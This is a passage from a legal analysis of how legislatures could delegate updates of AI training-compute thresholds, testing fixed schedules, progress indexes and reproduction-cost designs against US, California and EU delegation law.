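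A fixed schedule delegates almost nothing to an agency, since the legislature enacts every future number up front. With an index, an agency has to measure progress. Under a reproduction-cost threshold, the agency also has to judge whether a new model matches the reference model R, and a loosely written statute might let it choose R as well.

Much depends on whether an update takes arithmetic or judgment. An official's task is ministerial when the law leaves only one right answer, and discretionary when several answers would be defensible. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had both kinds of update. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts each year by California's consumer price index, to the nearest $100, which takes only arithmetic. But a state agency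 would have set a new compute threshold every year by weighing evidence about dangerous models.

Dividing the initial threshold T₀ by the index A(t) is just as mechanical, but someone has to produce A(t) first, and the published estimates give thresholds that differ by up to a factor of eight after one year. Applying an index is ministerial only if the statute fixes the models, the tests, the statistical method and the cut-off date for the data. Merger thresholds need only a one-line formula because another bureau already publishes the statistic. A reproduction-cost threshold can never be ministerial, because even with a named reference model, a list of tests and a margin, someone must decide whether a test was fair and a result genuine.

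### The intelligible-principle test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Courts let Congress leave details to the executive if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice. That phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which concerned a tariff rule that resembled a reproduction-cost threshold. The Tariff Act of 1922 required the President to adjust import duties until they equalised the cost of producing an article in the United States and in the main competing country. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the Act's maximum increase of 50%. An importer objected that only Congress could set the rate. The Supreme Court upheld the increase because Congress had chosen the aim and left the President to find out the costs. Foreign production costs were hard to measure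 in the 1920s, so a disputable estimate does not by itself make a delegation unlawful.

Congress can also pass a law that takes effect when an official finds that a specified event has happened. The Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. It told the President to suspend that treatment for any country whose duties on American goods were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it listed the rates that would then apply. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Court held that the President only ascertained the event on which Congress had made its law depend, and so did not make law himself. A compute statute could similarly provide that the threshold falls to a stated value once the agency finds that a developer has matched R with less compute than that value. Whether a developer has matched R is, if anything, a more factual question than whether a foreign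 tariff is unreasonable.

Some justices want a stricter test. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a sex-offender registration law that left the Attorney General to specify how it applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law five to three, but only four justices joined the main opinion, which read the statute as an order to register them all as soon as feasible. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, would have let Congress delegate little more than filling in details and finding the facts on which a rule depends.

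A fixed schedule would pass even the dissenters' test. A re-estimated index probably would too if the statute specified the method, because the agency would then only be finding facts. A reproduction-cost threshold would have a fair chance if Congress itself named the reference model and defined what counts as matching it. If the agency made both choices, it would be deciding how capable a model must be before the law applies, which is the policy question the dissenters would reserve for Congress.

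The looser test survived its most recent challenge. In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices, including the Chief Justice, upheld a fund that pays for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Telecommunications companies must contribute a share of their revenue, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates every quarter:

contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund / projected revenue of the companies.

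For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2%. The statute sets no rate or cap, and the challengers argued that it had to. The Court replied that a cap might not limit anything, since even one of $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers. The statute requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a floor and a ceiling, because twice what the programmes need would be excessive. The same reasoning applies to a threshold set at "the compute needed to match R", because an agency that deliberately published half or double that figure would be breaking the law.

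The challengers also objected that the statute defines the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC updates as technology advances. The Supreme Court answered that a definition fixed at, say, a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. Congress had kept the criteria constant and let the services that met them change. The case for a falling compute threshold is similar, since it keeps the capability constant and lets the compute figure change.

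The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give. The Supreme Court requires little when an agency defines a narrow technical term and more when the agency's decision affects the whole economy. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal to let a federal body define frontier models by their capabilities delegates more power than any of the three designs. It would probably still survive a challenge, because the Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking an intelligible principle, both in 1935.

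The nearest federal precedent for a falling schedule managed by an agency is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also potent greenhouse gases. Judge Pan (2025), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *IGas Holdings v. EPA*, explains that a 2020 Act requires an 85% cut in their production and consumption by 2036. Congress also set the intermediate steps, but it left the EPA to divide the allowances among companies, and the companies sued over that delegation. In their petition to the Supreme Court, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, they argued that the Act gives the agency "exactly zero direction". The appeals court had found that the Act gave the agency enough direction.

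On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take the case (Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*) and gave no explanation (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves in place a ruling that favours schedules with some administrative discretion.

The law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Court saw less need to tighten the delegation test because it had already restrained agencies in other ways. One is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political significance. A statute that orders an agency to lower the compute threshold by a stated method supplies that authority, but a general power to make rules might not.

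### Who may operate the formula

In 1985 Congress tried to eliminate the federal deficit with a formula. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a deficit ceiling that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991, and required automatic spending cuts whenever the projected deficit exceeded the ceiling by more than a specified margin. Two budget offices estimated the deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed their estimates and reported the required cuts to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts.

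The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, and someone who answers to Congress may not execute the law. The Court rejected the argument that the job was mechanical, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the statute and judge the estimates. A lower court had rejected the claim that the formula delegated too much power, and the Supreme Court did not reach that question. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office.

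Congress's audit and budget offices could therefore only advise on an index or a reproduction cost, and someone in the executive branch would have to issue the number. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress also could not let one chamber veto each update, though it could pass a new law.

An independent commission no longer offers much protection from the President. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* that on 29 June 2026 the Court struck down most of the limits that shielded such agencies. A drafter who fears political pressure on the threshold should instead rely on a detailed method and public data. The bureau that calculates the statistic behind the merger thresholds is part of the Commerce Department, so a figure can be trusted even if the agency that produces it isn't legally independent.

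A separate limit applies when a law gives power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave companies power over their own competitors. Congress responded with a law that let boards of producers only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

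*Consumers' Research* applied the same distinction to a non-profit company, owned by an association of telecommunications carriers, that helps the FCC calculate the contribution factor. The company just adds up the carriers' revenue figures. Estimating expenses takes more work, but the FCC's rules already determine who qualifies for a subsidy and how to calculate it, so the company makes no policy. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the results. The Supreme Court said it is enough that the figures cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

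A statute should not define the threshold as T₀ divided by whatever Epoch AI publishes. It could let Epoch AI calculate A(t) under federal rules, with the agency free to revise the result before issuing it. The reproduction-cost design raises a subtler worry, since a developer that matches R cheaply lowers the threshold for its rivals. This probably isn't a *Carter Coal* problem, because the developer only changes the facts and the agency decides what to conclude from them. It would become one if the agency had to accept the developer's own report.

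Government ownership does not remove every objection. A 2008 law let Amtrak, the national passenger railway, help write performance standards that also affected the freight companies whose tracks it uses. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government, so the limit on private delegation did not apply. The Court reasoned that the political branches created Amtrak, control its board and effectively set its budget. But in 2016 the appeals court found that the law still denied the freight companies due process by giving a self-interested competitor power over them. A committee on which laboratories vote on the threshold would have the same weakness, even if Congress created it. SB 1047's nine-member board would have included someone from the AI industry, but the bill barred members from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

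Courts have not settled how far private bodies may help enforce a law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a disagreement between two federal appeals courts over a private authority that polices horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority can investigate and fine people before the Commission reviews its actions. The Sixth Circuit thought later review was enough, partly because the Commission could write rules that give it more control over the authority. Both sides' petitions were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026.

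Until the Court resolves this, private testers should report scores and leave the finding of equivalence to the agency. The official who signs that finding may also need to be appointed as an officer of the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Constitution's appointment rules cover anyone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant federal authority. That could include the members of a permanent expert panel if their findings bind the agency.

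### Notice and comment

Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and answer the important ones. Congress is exempt, so a schedule it enacts as a table needs no rulemaking. An index update could skip the procedure under an exception for cases where comment is unnecessary, but only if the calculation leaves nothing to argue about. The update would be safer legally if the statute expressly exempted it from the procedure.

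An agency cannot avoid public comment by presenting a new number as an interpretation of an old rule. The Agriculture Department once required dangerous animals to be kept in a structure strong enough to contain them, then said in an internal memo that the surrounding fence must be eight feet high. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the eight-foot requirement against an owner with a six-foot fence. Nobody could derive that figure from the general rule, so the department had to invite comment on it. For the same reason, an agency would have to invite comment on an estimate that matching R takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

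A full rulemaking often takes a year or more, so a new threshold would be out of date before it took effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points to two faster procedures that Congress could authorise. Under interim final rulemaking, the new threshold takes effect immediately and the agency takes comments afterwards. Under direct final rulemaking, it takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a serious objection. Direct final rulemaking suits an index with a settled method. An interim final rule is better for a reproduction cost, because a single developer that disliked the result could block a direct final rule with a serious objection.

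Either way, the agency should hold one full rulemaking on the method and then apply that method quickly at each update. Companies could contest the choice of tests and data during that rulemaking, but not again every January. The statute should also set a date for each update. The same article cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

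The most accurate estimate of the cost of reproducing the reference model would use data that laboratories want kept secret. If the agency relies on confidential reports, people cannot comment usefully on evidence they have not seen. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), an appeals court faulted the FCC for withholding parts of the staff studies it had relied on. Congress could expressly allow the agency to rely on confidential reports if the agency publishes a summary and its method, and lets a court and the parties' outside lawyers examine the originals.

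### How a court would review a finding of equivalence

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer considerably to agencies on facts and technical judgments, and they respect choices that Congress has clearly given to an agency.

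Suppose an agency lowers the threshold to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP after finding that Phi-4 matches GPT-4, and a company sues. The case would raise several issues, and the court would not treat them all the same way.

| Issue | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|
| Does a model trained largely on other models' output count as a "reproduction"? | The court, by its own reading of the statute |
| Is a margin of two points acceptable? | The agency, within reason, if Congress told it to set the margin. Otherwise the court decides what "match" allows |
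| Do scores of 84.8% and 86.4% show a match within that margin? | The agency, if it considered the evidence and explained its conclusion |

If Congress leaves "match" undefined, a judge may have to choose between loss, a combined scale and a list of dangerous tasks, and that choice can change the threshold several-fold. Congress could prevent this by defining the term in the statute or expressly instructing the agency to define it. An index raises fewer legal questions at each update, but "algorithmic progress" would need a definition too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly objects to laws that would fix a limit in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, because there is no agreed way to calculate it.

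Courts give agencies more discretion in choosing data. In the HFC case, the judges accepted the EPA's decision to leave the 2020 market data out of its method, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds U.S. EPA's HFC Cap-and-Trade Program Under AIM Act*. An agency running an index might likewise leave out the LLaMA 3.1 models that Ho and colleagues distrusted, but it would have to give a good reason. Courts would not defer to an agency that deliberately skewed its estimate, as the 2013 biofuel ruling showed.

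### Fines and the number in force

The government may not punish people under a rule they had no fair way of knowing. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had changed its policy on fleeting swearing and nudity after the programmes aired. A compute threshold is much clearer than an indecency standard. A developer has fair notice if it can look up the current figure, and federal law generally treats publication in the Federal Register as notice to everyone.

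The duty must therefore depend on the published number, not directly on the compute needed to match R, which nobody observes. The agency must also publish the number before it applies. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly allows it. If the agency discovers in 2029 that its 2028 threshold was twice as high as it should have been, it can correct the next figure but cannot fine companies that relied on the old one.

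Ambiguity about what counts as training compute is a bigger danger than the moving threshold. A developer that counts only pre-training might honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agency, which also counts later training, gets 1.2 × 10²⁵. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), an appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of its own unclear rule but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have known of that reading in advance. All three designs need a published counting method, just as a constant threshold does.

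### California's retreat from delegation

SB 1047 would have openly delegated the threshold to the Government Operations Agency. The agency would have set two numbers by regulation, one for training and one for fine-tuning, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It would have had to aim at models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to consider how much compute known dangerous models had used, what thresholds federal law set, and what academics, companies and the open-source community thought. A new board would have had to approve the result. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stayed in force until it acted.

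By changing the compute threshold, the agency could have made the law narrower but hardly any broader. Under the text in AGORA, the law covered a newly trained model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, and the agency could not change that condition. At MIRI's price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about that much. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered almost no additional models, because a run of that size costs only $10 million. If the price of compute then halved, a developer could have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the law applied. A statute with a falling threshold should not combine it with a fixed minimum cost.

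California legislators then removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage and kept only yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this change among the concessions to opponents, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee's account suggests a political bargain more than a constitutional doubt, and California's courts are fairly permissive about delegation. The leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a proposed Alhambra ordinance that would have guaranteed the city's firefighters at least the average of what the City of Los Angeles and Los Angeles County paid theirs. Opponents said this let outsiders set Alhambra's wages. The state's Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because the voters would be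 settling the basic policy themselves, and because Los Angeles had to pay the wages it set and so had reason not to set them too high.

That reasoning supports an index based on a statistic produced for other purposes. It would offer less support if the statistic came from a group funded mainly by the regulated companies. For a reproduction-cost threshold, the legislature itself would need to choose R and add safeguards such as published reasons and a right of appeal.

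California is stricter about adopting another government's future rules. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), its Supreme Court said that a state law may adopt existing federal rules by reference, but that adopting future ones is generally an unlawful delegation. New York's highest court applied a similar principle in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), when it struck down a law that gave future federal industry codes the force of state law. *Kugler* softens the California rule, but a clause setting the state threshold at "whatever figure the federal government publishes" would still be open to challenge.

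A state agency can avoid the problem by reviewing each federal figure and adopting it by regulation. SB 53 already uses this approach elsewhere by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet conditions set in the act. California's rulemaking procedure normally allows at least 45 days for comment, so the agency could feasibly update the figure every year.

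### The European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a legislative act to give the European Commission power to supplement or amend the act's "non-essential elements", but the legislature must decide the essential elements itself. The act must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and may let the Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block an individual measure.

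The Court of Justice treats a matter as essential if it requires a political choice between conflicting interests. In 2012 it annulled rules the Council had adopted for patrols at the EU's sea borders under a power to add non-essential details. The rules gave border guards powers over people on intercepted ships, and the Court held that only the legislature could grant such powers.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also block a particular change within three months, or six if it requests an extension. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, that wait alone makes a new threshold 1.3 to 1.7 times too high, unless the Commission allows for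 the delay when setting it.

The number 10²⁵ is probably a non-essential element, since it only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the Act defines those capabilities separately. But that definition changes as the most advanced models improve, so the Commission would struggle to defend a threshold tied to GPT-4's fixed capability as reflecting the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act first. A falling schedule and an index that divides 10²⁵ by measured progress have the same difficulty, although Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms as a reason to change the threshold.

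It is also unclear whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula. If it did, the Parliament and the Council could object only once, before they knew any of the resulting thresholds. A dated table avoids this, because both institutions would see every value in advance. For the other designs, a separate delegated act for each update is safer, though slower.

A court can also annul a delegated act because of the test it relies on. An EU directive required energy labels to show how much power an appliance consumes in use. The Commission's delegated rules for vacuum cleaners based the labels on tests with an empty dust container, and the manufacturer Dyson sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the rules because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive. A court might annul threshold rules for a similar reason if their equivalence test gave models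 far smaller token budgets than real users do and the legislation referred to capabilities in actual use.

EU limits on delegating power to outside bodies go back to *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had left a scheme for equalising scrap-metal prices to two private bodies, and an Italian steel company challenged the levy they calculated. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion. In 2014 the Court applied this principle less strictly. It upheld an EU agency's power to ban certain financial trades in an emergency because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the agency's decision.

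A research group could therefore calculate A(t) for the Commission by a prescribed method, but it could not decide which models belong in the data or whether a disputed model matches R. The AI Act's scientific panel can lawfully alert the Commission to a model because the Commission makes the decision.

EU law also requires publication. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport turned back a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, for carrying tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The list of banned items was in an annex that the EU had never published. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not bind individuals. An unpublished compute threshold would be just as unenforceable. If the threshold were published but the evidence behind it were confidential, the issue would be whether a company could see enough of that evidence to defend itself.

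### The main weakness of each design

| Design | Main legal weakness | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Very little in the table itself, but a clause that lets an agency reopen the rate delegates that choice. In the EU, the present definition of high-impact capabilities may not allow a fixed-capability line | Enact every value and date. State what triggers a correction and cap its size. In the EU, amend the definition |
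| Re-estimated index | The choice of data and method can hide policy decisions, and a private group may end up with the final say | Put the aim and main method in the statute, hold one full rulemaking on the details, and have an executive agency review and publish each figure |
| Reproduction-cost threshold | The agency may decide what counts as a match, and so how capable a model must be before the law applies, partly on secret evidence | Name R and define a match in the statute, let the agency set only the margin and tests within limits, publish reasons, and give courts access to the confidential data |
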